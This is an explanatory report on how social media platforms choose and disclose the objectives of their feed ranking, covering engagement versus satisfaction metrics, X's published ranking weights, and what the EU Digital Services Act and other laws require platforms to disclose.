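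But they also agreed that engagement alone isn't the best way to retain users. Most platforms give substantial weight to quality scores, which rate an item, for instance as clickbait or spam, regardless of who is viewing it. Participants thought that many of these scores significantly increase long-term retention. The best public evidence is a holdout experiment in which Facebook kept some users off its quality measures and compared them with everyone else. After a month these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years they were less active than other users, so a short test would have been misleading, as with YouTube's tabloid videos.

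This is encouraging for anyone who wants better feeds, because it means some improvements also raise retention. But this support is limited, since even a company that cares only about retention will keep a quality score that raises retention. The public examples concern clickbait, ad-filled sites and tabloid videos, and they don't show that every worthwhile goal would have the same effect.

The staff were more cautious about surveys. Five of the seven platforms already predicted users' answers to questions about particular items, and several had at least one such model whose predictions correlated with long-term retention. Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence for that correlation. One platform reported that the correlation between its predictions and users' real answers was typically only about 0.2, so the predictions accounted for roughly 4% of the variation in answers.

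According to the review, a platform can also try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question whose answers justify a more controversial demotion. Former employees have said that Facebook chose "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation. If so, users could learn little from the wording about why the company wanted their answers.

Ranking changes usually shift broad outcomes such as wellbeing and polarisation only slightly, by less than 0.05 standard deviations within six months, according to the review. The later results of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge fall within that limit. In 2018, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people and found no difference in general wellbeing between users with the new "meaningful social interactions" ranking and a group kept off it for six months, although Facebook had given wellbeing as its reason for the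 change.

A small average effect can hide a larger effect on some users. For example, an average change of 1% could be a 10% change for a tenth of users and no change for the rest. Experiments on individual users also do not measure how publishers and politicians adapt to a new rule. These missed effects may be small, but a null result does not prove that there is no harm.

### The case for engagement

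None of these experiments shows that a large platform could stop using engagement to rank posts. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge mostly rearranged or replaced some of the 30 to 50 items that each platform had already selected, so it tested corrections to commercial ranking. Milli and colleagues' stated preference feed needed a survey answer for every tweet, which no platform has. A platform would have to predict the missing answers, and if its predictions were as weak as the 0.2 correlation in the review, a feed ranked only by surveys might suit people worse than one ranked by their behaviour.

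Engagement also carries information about what people value. Users rated the posts Twitter selected slightly above those in the chronological feed, and their likes and reposts agreed with their values. The workshop participants found that actions requiring effort or intent, such as bookmarking an item or writing a longer comment, predict retention better than more casual ones. Chronological ranking also has downsides. It raised the share of posts from untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram, although the algorithmic feeds it was compared with used quality scores as well as engagement.

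Companies can also answer that their goal is long-run retention rather than clicks. *Ranking by engagement* (2023) argues that leaders care most about retention, usually measured by the number of daily users, and would give up substantial engagement to get it. An adult who chooses to come back for years presumably gets something from the service. Bernstein and colleagues also take seriously a democratic argument for engagement, that by connecting like-minded people it can help marginalised groups find each other and gain a voice. A rule that rewarded only posts with approval from both parties could bury such a group's posts. Bernstein and colleagues add that engagement ranking also makes it easier for harassers to reach these groups.

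This is a strong case for keeping engagement in the formula, but a weaker one for using it to define success. People also return out of habit, as the Meta survey on return visits illustrated. "Engagement" also covers behaviour as different as saving an article and replying angrily to a stranger. Based on Epstein and colleagues' evidence, the choice of which kind of engagement to use may matter most.

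### Where better metrics conflict

Critics of engagement often write as if satisfaction, civility and a healthy democracy would all improve together. An invented example shows why they may not. Suppose a platform has three political posts to rank for one reader:

| Post | Chance that the reader replies | Chance that the reader wants more like it | Approval in the less favourable party |
|---|---|---|---|
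| An opponent's insult | 9% | 10% | 5% |
| An ally's attack on the other party | 5% | 70% | 10% |
| An opponent's civil argument | 2% | 40% | 45% |

Ranking by replies puts the opponent's insult first. Ranking by satisfaction instead puts the ally's attack first, much as the stated preference feed kept posts attacking the other side. Only ranking by approval across parties puts the civil argument first, and this reader would enjoy that less than the ally's attack. Either of the last two rules could pass as an improvement on ranking by engagement, but they put different posts first.

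The same conflict appeared in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, where Add News reduced polarisation but made people's experience worse. Whether satisfaction conflicts with a social goal seems to depend on how designers pursue that goal. On Bluesky, users of the less toxic feed enjoyed the platform more, perhaps because that feed mainly held back a small number of extreme posters and did not insert unrequested news.

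Social goals also conflict with one another. Bernstein and colleagues point out that Facebook's attempt to encourage conversation between friends helped to spread misinformation. Demoting misinformation, however, may also demote sources that part of the public trusts and wants to read. They propose that designers model the competing values explicitly, so that people can at least see what is lost when a system changes. The proposal doesn't settle who should decide, but they doubt that it should be a single chief executive.

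Stray and Hadfield (2023), in WIRED's *A Unique Experiment That Could Make Social Media Better*, described a planned experiment that would have used people's experience over several months to guide the ranking of Facebook posts. Their team, working with Meta, intended to ask paid volunteers repeatedly over three months about things like time spent with friends online and good advice received. The team would train a model to identify which sources and topics were associated with better answers, then repeat the experiment using posts predicted to improve people's answers over time.

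The experiment would have tested whether a platform can aim directly at long-term benefit, which is the central hope of Meta's critics. A platform would still have had to choose a metric, because a feed that brings people good advice from friends may not improve their view of political opponents. Stray and Hadfield acknowledged this and did not recommend their own questions to other companies. Their contract with Meta guaranteed a scientific publication and the right to explain publicly if the project stopped. They had not run the experiment when they wrote in March 2023, and the team does not appear to have published any results since.

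## What have platforms disclosed about their objectives?

The academics who built experimental feeds published their ranking rules along with their results. Platforms disclose less, and a company that calls itself transparent may have published anything from a slogan to working code. It could disclose six things:

| Level | Example | What an outsider can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Name of a goal | "Viewer satisfaction" | Compare it with the company's other statements |
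| List of signals | Likes, watch time, survey answers | See what kinds of data could affect the ranking |
| Definition of each metric | "Satisfied" means four or five stars out of five | Judge the metric's construct validity |
| Weights | 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply | Work out which predictions would put one item above another |
| Trained model | The network that predicts each user's reactions | Reproduce the ranking of real items |
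| Measured results | Change in satisfaction compared with a holdout group | Judge whether the company is reaching its goal |

A trained model consists of millions or billions of internal numbers called parameters. Engineers often call these "weights" too, but they are separate from the weights in the value model, and a company can publish one without the other.

Companies don't always disclose definitions, weights and results in that order. YouTube reported a measured 70% fall for borderline videos without fully defining the category. X has published weights but no results, and a weight means little without a definition of the term it multiplies.

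### YouTube, Meta, TikTok and Pinterest

The three largest video and social media companies all name a goal and list signals on pages written for users. Beyond that, their disclosures are patchy:

| Level | YouTube | Meta | TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Long-term viewer satisfaction | Content that each user will find valuable | Videos that match each user's interests |
| Signals | Listed | Listed for each system | Listed in broad groups |
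| Definitions | Partial, for "valued watchtime" | Partial, in engineers' posts and papers | Team metrics known from a leak |
| Weights | No | No current ones | Form of the formula leaked, without values |
| Trained model | No | No | No |
| Measured results | A few headline figures | Tests of single changes | Occasional research papers |

Meta published 22 "system cards" in June 2023, two months before European transparency rules began to apply to it. Each card is a web page that explains one ranking system on Facebook or Instagram, such as Feed or Stories. It describes the ranking steps and lists signals and some of the system's predictions. The cards don't include weights, so a reader can learn that Facebook predicts comments but not whether a comment counts as much as one like or as many as 30, as it could on the leaked 2018 scale.

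Companies tend to tell other engineers more than they tell users. Meta's researchers published the thresholds at which their return survey raises or lowers a post, and Google's researchers published the reward function for a platform they didn't name. But readers can't tell from such a paper whether the company still uses the method, or ever used it for all users.

TikTok's *How TikTok recommends videos #ForYou* (2020) lists three groups of signals: how a user interacts with videos, information about the video such as captions and sounds, and settings such as language and device. It says that finishing a long video is a strong sign of interest and gets more weight than, for example, living in the same country as the creator, but it doesn't give values for the weights.

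A leak filled in part of the picture. Smith (2021), in the New York Times article *How TikTok Reads Your Mind*, described an internal document called "TikTok Algo 101", which engineers in Beijing had written for colleagues without technical training. TikTok confirmed that it was authentic. It gave the company's ultimate goal as adding daily active users, and named retention and time spent as the two metrics to optimise. It also contained a simplified formula:

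score = P(like) × V(like) + P(comment) × V(comment) + E(playtime) × V(playtime) + P(play) × V(play)

Here E(playtime) is the expected viewing time and each V is a weight. The document did not give the values of V, which matter a lot because the formula adds probabilities, which can't exceed 1, to a time. If TikTok measured playtime in seconds and set V(playtime) at 0.1, an expected 30 seconds of viewing would add 3 points, while a like that was certain to happen, with a weight of 1, would add 1. The leak shows that TikTok's ranking had the usual form of a value model, and the two metrics are more informative about the objective than the public list of signals was.

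Pinterest has named a metric for one component of its system. Subbian (2026), in *Weight Coding*, describes how a language model improved Pinterest's image search by editing a trained model's parameters without retraining it. In live tests, saves per user from the edited source rose by between 8.4% and 10.7%, which Subbian describes as in line with the company's business objectives. A save, which adds an image to a user's collection, is easy to define and count, but the paper does not establish whether people who save more are more satisfied.

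Subbian's method also shows why a list of weights may not be enough. The edits could steer the model towards fresh content or products, and such edits can change which candidates reach the final formula without changing any number in it.

### Twitter's goals before the code

X has disclosed more than any of these companies, but it has had two goals that sound like measures of users' welfare and never published a definition of either.

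In March 2018, Jack Dorsey, chief executive of Twitter (now X), committed the company to increasing the "health, openness, and civility" of public conversation and promised public accountability for progress. He cited work by Cortico, a non-profit linked to MIT, which had proposed four indicators of a healthy conversation: whether people pay attention to the same topics, accept the same facts, encounter a variety of opinions, and are receptive to them.

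Twitter then asked outside researchers to propose metrics, and in July 2018 it chose two teams from more than 230 applications. One team, led by Rebekah Tromble of Leiden University, planned to measure how much people engage with opposing views and to distinguish incivility, which can be part of a heated but useful argument, from intolerance towards a group. Twitter started more carefully than Facebook did with MSI, because it asked for definitions before it announced a number. But it does not appear to have ever published a health score that outsiders could follow over time.

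Elon Musk bought Twitter (now X) in October 2022 and later gave it another goal, to maximise "unregretted user-seconds". In January 2025 he said the platform was promoting too much negative content, which "technically grows user time, but not unregretted user time". This distinction addresses the main weakness of watch time as a proxy. To use it, X would have to decide how to measure regret. It could ask users straight after a post or the next morning, about single posts or whole sessions, and the answers would probably differ. X has not published a method for measuring regret.

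### The code of 2023

Twitter published part of its recommendation code on GitHub in March 2023. The release included the weights of its engagement formula, which was the usual weighted sum of predicted reactions. No major platform had published these weights before, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm*.

The weights were not in the main code, which contained only zeros as placeholders. *Engagement Weight Calculator*, a third-party site, traces the real values to the notes for a separate set of machine learning files. A like counted for 0.5, a reply for 13.5, and a reply that the post's author then engaged with for 75.

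A different figure for replies circulated at first. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, reported a weight of 27 for a reply and 1 for a repost. The Knight First Amendment Institute noted that Twitter had already changed the file once since the release, which probably explains the discrepancy. News reports were still repeating the figure of 27 almost three years later.

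CSMaP also listed what was missing, including key parameters, the models' input features, and the data. An outsider could therefore see how Twitter combined its predictions but could not reproduce them. The Knight First Amendment Institute found it encouraging that the formula gave a high weight to negative feedback such as "not interested", because users could improve their feeds by spending a little time giving it.

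Musk had promised to keep the code up to date. Social Media Today reported in January 2026 that X had not done so.

### The releases of January and May 2026

On 10 January 2026 Musk promised to publish X's new algorithm within seven days and again every four weeks, with notes on what had changed, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). X released the code on 20 January. By then it had replaced much of its older system with Phoenix, a model based on the design of Grok, the language model of X's sister company xAI. Phoenix predicts a user's reactions from what they have liked, replied to and shared.

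X said it had excluded the weights from this release "for security reasons". Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) collected responses from several academics. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, called the code "redacted" and said it gave a pretence of transparency, because nobody could use it for an audit. Mohsen Foroughifar of Carnegie Mellon University wanted to know what data X had trained the model on, since biased data could bias the ranking regardless of the rest of the code. Ruggero Lazzaroni, who simulates social networks at the University of Graz, said researchers had the code to run the algorithm but not the model it needed.

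Thickstun also argued that X's move to a large neural network had made the system more opaque, even to its own engineers. The 2023 formula already used predicted probabilities, so Lazzaroni exaggerated the change by describing it as one from counting real likes and replies to predicting them. The bigger change was in how X made the predictions. In the notes for its May update, X (2026) wrote that it had removed every hand-designed feature and most hand-written rules, and that the model now learned what was relevant from users' engagement.

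Critics have accused Musk of increasing the reach of his own posts and of accounts close to his views. In *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI questioned whether publishing part of the code could settle the matter.

The next update came on 15 May, 16 weeks after the first release rather than four. It partly answered Lazzaroni's complaint. X added a small trained version of Phoenix (a download of about three gigabytes) and a script that runs retrieval and ranking in sequence. With only two layers, this model could show how the parts fit together but could not reproduce anyone's feed on X. The update also included classifiers for spam and rule-breaking posts, and the code that places advertisements.

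The May notes give the same general formula and list 15 predicted actions, from likes and replies to mutes and reports, but they don't give the weight of each action. X had now released its code twice in a year without these weights, although it had published weights in 2023.

### What X added in August

In July 2026 Musk announced that he would publish X's entire codebase. Hutchinson (2026), in *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase*, observed that Musk's earlier offers of transparency had fallen short. The release on 13 August made the public code 10 to 15 times larger, according to a TechCrunch report excerpted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, but it still did not cover everything. Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, said people could run some of the systems, such as the ranker, outside the company.

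Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a report for a Russian security news site, lists the new material. X added the weights, the filters that hide posts, the systems that score spam and abuse, and the code it uses to train and run Phoenix. For people without X's computers, it supplied scaled-down configurations and synthetic data. Set against the complaints of January, the result was mixed:

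| Complaint about the January release | State after August |
|---|---|
| X withheld the weights | Published |
| Researchers had no model to run | Full code and small versions; no reported release of the production model's parameters |
| X disclosed nothing about its training data | Training code and synthetic data, but not the real data |
| A neural network makes most of the decisions | Unchanged |

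X said it wanted people to find out "whether a platform is limiting their reach", according to Hutchinson (2026) in *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning*. This is a different question from the one researchers had asked. Many users suspected X of shadowbanning, which means reducing the visibility of someone's posts without telling them. The company therefore also began testing a page called "Under the Hood", where some users can download a summary of the labels that may have limited their posts' visibility in the past month. This helps users who wonder why few people see their posts, but it doesn't tell readers why their feed contains the posts it does.

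These are the main weights in the August code, from Antipov's report and *A Like Is Worth 0.5*:

| Predicted reaction | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copying the post's link | 20 |
| Replying, quoting or sending by direct message | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Sharing in the ordinary way | 2 |
| Reposting | 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Opening the post | 0.4 |
| Following a link to another site | 0.2 |
| Each second spent on the post | 0.004 |
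| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| Pressing "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

X now gives a predicted reply ten times the weight of a predicted like, down from 27 times in 2023. The model that makes the predictions has also changed, so the lower ratio doesn't prove that X cares less about conversation. Muting has almost twice the penalty of blocking, although most people would consider a block the stronger reaction. The weights partly compensate for how rare each action is, so muting may have the larger penalty because it is less common than blocking. Outsiders can't separate how bad X considers a reaction from how rare it is unless X publishes the frequencies.

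### Working through the August weights

Suppose Phoenix predicts that a user has a 10% chance of liking a post, a 1% chance of replying and a 1 in 2,000 chance of reporting it. Leaving out the other reactions, the score is

0.5 × 0.10 + 5 × 0.01 − 234 × 0.0005 = 0.05 + 0.05 − 0.117 = −0.017

The small chance of a report outweighs everything else. The score reaches zero when the chance of a report is about 1 in 2,340.

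This post is unusually likely to be reported, however. According to Antipov, a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. A typical post with a 10% chance of a like would therefore have at most about a 1 in 10,000 chance of a report. Its penalty would be at most about 0.023, and its score at least about 0.077.

*A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that X's code converts all negative scores to values in a narrow band just above zero. Posts with these scores keep their order relative to one another but rank below every post with a better score. Since the system picks only 50 posts from a few thousand candidates and shows about 35, the post in the example would almost certainly not appear.

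For original posts by people who follow the user and are followed back, X raises the weight on a reply from 5 to 20. If the post in the example met this condition, its reply term would rise from 0.05 to 0.20 and its total would be 0.133, which would reverse the outcome. An outsider relying on a published list that gave only "reply: 5" would have reached the wrong answer for such posts.

Other rules apply after the sum. If an author has several posts among the candidates, each one after the first gets a smaller multiplier:

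multiplier = 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ⁿ

where n is the number of posts by that author already placed higher. The first post keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5% and the third about 44%. X may also lift one post by a little-known author to around the 15th position, and it spreads out posts that resemble one another. Finally, the advertising system can rearrange posts so that advertisements appear next to suitable ones. X may have removed most hand-written rules from its predictions, but it kept quite a few for deciding what to do with them.

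Readers of the code have also disagreed about a simpler matter, the age at which posts are filtered out. Engadget reported that the January version removed posts more than a day old, and Antipov gave the limit in August as 48 hours. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* found that the limit depends on where the post comes from, so no single figure applies to every post. X could have prevented this confusion by briefly explaining the rule.

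### Is there a term for regret?

None of the 15 predictions in X's May notes measures satisfaction or regret, and neither reading of the August code reports a weight for them. The feed has a place for a survey at the 12th position, so X does ask some users questions, but no published weight connects their answers to the ranking.

The formula's closest equivalents to unregretted time are a term that adds 0.004 for every second a user is likely to spend on a post and one that subtracts 43.2 times the chance that the user will press "not interested". A 1 in 180 chance of a press therefore cancels a minute of attention. Together, the terms would be a reasonable substitute for unregretted time if people who regretted a post usually pressed the button. Many probably scroll on instead or reply angrily, and an angry reply raises the score.

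An invented comparison shows the difference. To measure unregretted seconds directly, X could multiply the expected time by the chance that the user won't regret it:

| Post | Expected seconds | Chance of regret | Chance of "not interested" | Unregretted seconds | X's two terms combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infuriating argument | 60 | 80% | 0.1% | 12 | 0.197 |
| Pleasant photograph | 20 | 10% | 0% | 18 | 0.080 |

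Ranking by unregretted seconds puts the photograph first, while X's two terms strongly favour the argument. The calculation assumes that the model predicts time in plain seconds, and the other terms could change the order.

X may use unregretted time elsewhere, perhaps as a team metric that would not appear in the ranking code. If so, the most important part of the objective would be missing from everything X has published. The simpler explanation is that Musk's phrase describes an intention that X has never turned into a metric. The public record is consistent with both explanations.

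### Does X run the code it published?

The August release suggests that the published code produces the live feed. Slashdot readers questioned this within days, and one wrote that there was no way to verify it. On 15 July, Musk had already promised to invite third-party reviewers to confirm that the system in use matched the public code, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). By early December, X did not appear to have named any reviewers or published a result.

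Outsiders can't easily do this check. They can see the order of posts in a feed, but to recompute it they would need about 60 predictions for every candidate post, made by the production model from that user's history. The published settings also may not apply to everyone. Some values depend on which experiment a user is in, and several features in the code are off by default, including an alternative way of scoring posts. X could turn one of them on for some users without changing anything the public can see.

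Platforms also adjust their weights often, as the Knight First Amendment Institute pointed out after the 2023 release, so a published list stays useful only while the company keeps it current. The weights in the table above are from August.

None of the releases from 2023 to August 2026 is known to include measured effects on users. Most of what the public knows about those effects comes from people outside the company. For example, Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a Stanford-led study that found X's feed wrongly counts outrage as interest. X could test Musk's goal by using a holdout group and asking users about regret, and it could publish the results without releasing more code.

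DiResta and Kramer (2026), in *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand*, introduce MySky, a much smaller project that gives users of the social network Bluesky a feed whose ranking they can inspect and change. Jonathan Stray, who worked on the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, built it with Renée DiResta. On X, by contrast, a reader can study the general ranking formula but can't see the predictions that put a particular post at the top of the feed.

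## What does the law require platforms to disclose?

X chose to leave its weights out of the code it released in January 2026 and chose to add them in August. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), which has applied in full since February 2024, is the main law that limits such choices for the largest platforms. Its strictest duties fall on "very large online platforms", which have more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as YouTube, Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X.

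The articles on recommender systems don't use the words "objective", "metric" or "weight". How far the DSA reaches any of them depends on the article and on who receives the information:

| Article | Who learns something | Definition of a metric | Its weight | Its measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27: main parameters | Everyone | Not expressly | Only reasons for relative importance | No |
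| 38: option without profiling | Users | No | No | No |
| 34, 35: risk assessment and mitigation | Regulators, and the public in part | Only if it bears on a risk | Only if it bears on a risk | Yes, for listed harms |
| 37, 42: audits and published reports | Auditors, and the public in part | Auditors can ask | Auditors can ask | Mainly whether the platform obeys the law |
| 40: regulators' access | Regulators | Yes | Yes | Yes |
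| 40: researchers' access | Approved researchers | If a study of systemic risk needs it | Same condition | Same condition |

### What users are told

Article 27, which also covers smaller platforms, requires a company to describe the "main parameters" of its recommender systems in plain language in its terms and conditions. The description must include the most significant criteria and "the reasons for the relative importance of those parameters", according to the final text published by the Council of the EU.

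The invented platform from the first worked example, which weighted a reply ten times as heavily as a like, could write: "We consider likes, replies and whether you would be satisfied. Replies matter most, because people reply to posts they care about." This would arguably comply, because it lists the criteria, identifies the most important one and gives a reason. But a reader still couldn't tell how much weight satisfaction gets or which survey answers count as "satisfied".

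Lawyers disagree about how much more Article 27 requires. The law firm Freshfields, in *DSA decoded 10 algorithmic transparency under the DSA*, reads it as not requiring information on every parameter. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) interprets the word "reasons" more strictly, to mean that a platform must have chosen its parameters and weights by some human logic, and that a statistical correlation found by a machine may not be enough. That would be a difficult standard to meet for a system like X's, in which a neural network learns what is relevant from users' behaviour.

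Neither reading clearly covers team metrics. Article 27 concerns parameters "used in" recommender systems, but a company uses a launch criterion to decide which system to run. A platform that launched only changes that increased time spent could probably describe its ranking accurately without mentioning that criterion.

Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer at least one option for each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling, such as a chronological feed. Users can therefore leave a feed whose objective they distrust, but Article 38 doesn't require the platform to tell them what that objective is. In September 2026 the EU's data protection authorities added, in the EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR*, that platforms should present the options equally, should not nudge users towards the profiled one, and should stop profiling them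 while the other is on. Amazon challenged the Article 38 duty, along with its own designation as a very large platform, in *Amazon EU Sarl v Commission* (2025) and lost at first instance.

### How platforms have complied

*Navigating the Digital Services Act* (Reviglio and Fabbri, 2024) examined Instagram and TikTok. Both platforms explained their ranking signals, Instagram in more detail, but on separate pages linked from the terms and conditions, which may not satisfy Article 27 of the Act. Users could filter out keywords but couldn't change any ranking parameter. The paper concludes that the platforms ignored the article's provisions on user control. That is debatable, because the article requires a control only where a platform offers several ranking options. Reviglio and Fabbri point out that this gives companies a reason not to offer them.

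A published explanation can also be wrong. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as its reason for recommending 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything.

Outside auditors are supposed to catch such problems. Article 37 makes each very large platform pay for an independent audit at least once a year and give the auditors access to all relevant data. But the first audits, published in late 2024, had no common standard. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *From Ambiguity to Accountability* compares how companies defined the terms of Article 27 and how auditors tested them:

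| Platform | Company's definition of "main parameters" | What the auditor did |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | None given | Compared recommendations before and after changing a user's options |
| Facebook | None reported | Read documentation, examined one sample change and checked that controls were easy to reach |
| Snap | "Primary factors determining output" | Inspected code, documentation and internal reports |
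| TikTok | "Broad categories of signals" | Inspected the controls and how TikTok had chosen its parameters |
| X | None given | Cut back planned tests because experts weren't available |

TikTok's definition of "main parameters" almost guarantees that it complies. If the main parameters are only broad categories, TikTok can disclose them by listing those categories, without mentioning any weight or metric. TikTok also defined "easily accessible" for its auditor but blacked out the definition in the public report.

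The institute found no sign that auditors had considered predictions, weights or user surveys when judging which criteria were most significant. An auditor of X wrote that the reasons for a parameter's importance "may not be static or continuous" because of the kind of models X uses. This is probably true, so a reason X publishes in January could be out of date by March.

Solarova and colleagues read the audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and noticed that platforms seemed to fare worse when there was more candour. KPMG, TikTok's auditor, said it couldn't get enough evidence that users' choices had properly changed the recommendations throughout the period, and reached a negative conclusion. Ernst & Young faced similar difficulties with the other platforms but reached favourable conclusions, and its reports on Facebook and Instagram were nearly identical. The researchers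 read only the public versions, and the confidential annexes may contain stronger tests.

### Risk reports

Articles 34 and 35 come closest to requiring platforms to examine how a ranking affects people. At least once a year, a very large platform must assess "systemic risks", which include serious harm to users' physical and mental wellbeing, and must consider whether the design of its recommender system contributes to them. It must then take effective measures to reduce these risks, which can include testing and changing the system. Article 42 requires it to publish the results of the assessment along with the audit, but lets it remove confidential information if it sends regulators the full version and its reasons for the removals.

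These duties concern harm rather than the company's own claims. For example, a platform that says it maximises satisfaction doesn't have to report whether satisfaction rose, unless failing to raise it would amount to a systemic risk.

*Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) shows how little a published report can contain. In 2025 TikTok acknowledged that repeated videos on one theme may affect wellbeing even when each video is within its rules. It rated "Online Engagement Risks" only as a whole, as medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them. Its main safeguard, "dispersion", avoids recommending a run of similar videos, but TikTok doesn't say in the report how many similar videos are too many.

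TikTok supported the lower rating partly with figures on videos it had removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. Dispersion applies to videos that don't break the rules, so those figures can't show whether it works. Isola adds that TikTok measured its user controls by how many people adopted them, not by what the controls changed.

### What regulators and researchers can obtain

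Article 40 is the only provision that clearly covers the whole objective. If regulators ask, a very large platform must explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its recommender systems. That would include the wording of a survey, the weight given to its predicted answers and the result of an A/B test. *Regulating high-reach AI* (2024) argues that transparency towards oversight bodies matters more than disclosure to the public. Disclosure to regulators can go deeper, since a company has less reason to fear that competitors or spammers will see the answers. But regulators are allowed to use the data only to check compliance with the DSA, and users have to trust that the regulators asked the right questions.

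The same article gives approved researchers access to unpublished data. They must belong to a research organisation, be free of commercial interests and study systemic risks in the EU or the measures against them. A researcher who wanted to know whether "valued watchtime" measures value would have to connect the question to such a risk. Platforms can ask the regulator to change a request that threatens trade secrets or security. The European Commission, the EU's executive, adopted the detailed rules in July 2025, and the law firm Hogan Lovells expected difficulties in applying them.

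Bekavac and Mayer (2026) write in *A Code-Level Audit of X* that access may extend to source code. They found 13 points at which X's public code depends on models, services, lists or settings that X has not released, so a researcher would need to request these as well as the code.

### The cases against TikTok

The Commission issued three sets of preliminary findings against TikTok in 2026. These are formal accusations that the company can answer before a final decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The Commission appears not to have made a final decision on any of the three by early December.

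The first set of preliminary findings, on 6 February, concerned addictive design. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) lists infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and the "highly personalised recommender system" as part of that design. PocketGamer.biz's *European Commission finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act* reports that investigators were concerned about how much minors used the app at night and how often people reopened it. Both would count as successes for a team judged on time spent or retention, the two metrics in TikTok's leaked document. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless", according to Stokel-Walker's *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (2026). The July findings concerned the protection of minors, according to Chen's *EU says TikTok hasn't done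 enough to ensure minors' safety* (2026).

The third set, on 6 November, dealt with ranking. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes "rabbit holes", in which a feed keeps recommending more of what a user has interacted with, even when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. Officials told reporters that this was the first time regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations.

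According to the Commission's press release, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026), when someone repeatedly watches or likes videos about weight loss, the system "interprets these interactions as positive signs of interest". This is an objection to the construct validity of these interactions as a measure of interest, since a person who watches such videos out of worry or compulsion produces the same logs as one who enjoys them.

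The Commission also found that the algorithm gives viewing time priority over a user's choice to see less of something. Officials said that pressing "not interested" stops working after a while (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*). As a hypothetical example of how this could happen, suppose a system keeps an interest score for each topic, adds 1 point per minute watched and subtracts 10 when the user presses the button. After 20 more half-minute videos on the topic, the score is back where it started. Viewing can cancel out the press, despite the press's larger weight, because users watch videos far more often than they press the button.

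The investigators used TikTok's internal documents and data, and analysed about 20,000 videos with psychologists, psychiatrists and design experts. One official said they "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". The investigators are keeping their test methods secret to stop platforms from preparing for them, so outsiders can't yet check the findings any better than they can check TikTok's own claims.

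TikTok replied that the Commission's statements were "fundamentally inaccurate" and distorted how the platform works, and that it gives users "direct and intuitive control" (Chan, 2026, *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*). The company will be able to examine the evidence and answer in writing.

The Commission wants TikTok to stop basing recommendations on viewing time and to rely more on users' explicit preferences. This would remove the signal the Commission considers most misleading, but leave TikTok with much less data about each user. Explicit preferences wouldn't solve the whole problem, because someone with an eating disorder may ask for more weight-loss videos.

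The Commission's case against TikTok rests on Articles 34 and 35 and does not accuse the company of describing its parameters badly. A platform could publish every weight and still break the law if its recommendations harmed people. In September the Commission also proposed a KIDS Act that would stop platforms from relying *solely* on engagement to recommend content to children. Unless the final text sets a minimum weight for other signals, a platform might comply by adding a satisfaction term with a negligible weight.

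Officials said they were looking at other platforms too. In January 2026 the Commission had already extended an investigation of X to cover its move to a recommender based on Grok. Another EU law, the Digital Markets Act, limits how the largest companies rank their own products, but Franck and Peitz (2026) conclude in *Recommendation Power* that it doesn't regulate the power to recommend as such. They distinguish 16 possible objectives, from independent advice to advertising revenue, and warn that regulators can't simply infer a recommender's objective from its design.

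### China's filing rules

China has required some companies to register their algorithms since March 2022. Under its rules on algorithmic recommendation, a service that can influence public opinion or mobilise people must file the type of algorithm, its field of use and a self-assessment report with the state within ten working days of launch. Companies must also tell users the basic principles, purpose and main workings of their systems. The regulator publishes short entries from the filings but not the self-assessments, so, as with Article 40 of the DSA, the government can learn much more than the public.

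Chinese users get one control that EU law doesn't require. Reviglio and Fabbri report that platforms in China must show users the interest tags inferred about them and let them remove tags. On Douyin, TikTok's Chinese counterpart, a user can select "traditional snacks" and set how much weight it gets in recommendations. The tags show how the system classifies a person's tastes, but not how it weighs a like against a minute of viewing.

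### US state laws and compelled speech

The United States has no federal equivalent of the DSA, and states have taken different approaches. California's SB 976 requires a parent's consent before a platform shows a minor a personalised feed, but it doesn't require the platform to explain the feed. Rijo (2026) reports in *TikTok faces one-hour default teen feed limit in California after court loss* that TikTok lost its initial court challenge to the law, so its teenage users in California face a default feed limit of one hour a day. TikTok could still appeal.

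Minnesota's Prohibiting Social Media Manipulation Act, passed in 2024, comes closer to requiring platforms to define what they measure. Platforms must explain publicly how they assess users' perceptions of the quality of content and how they use those assessments in ranking. For a company that ranks by satisfaction surveys, this requirement is more direct than Article 27's, although a vague explanation might still comply.

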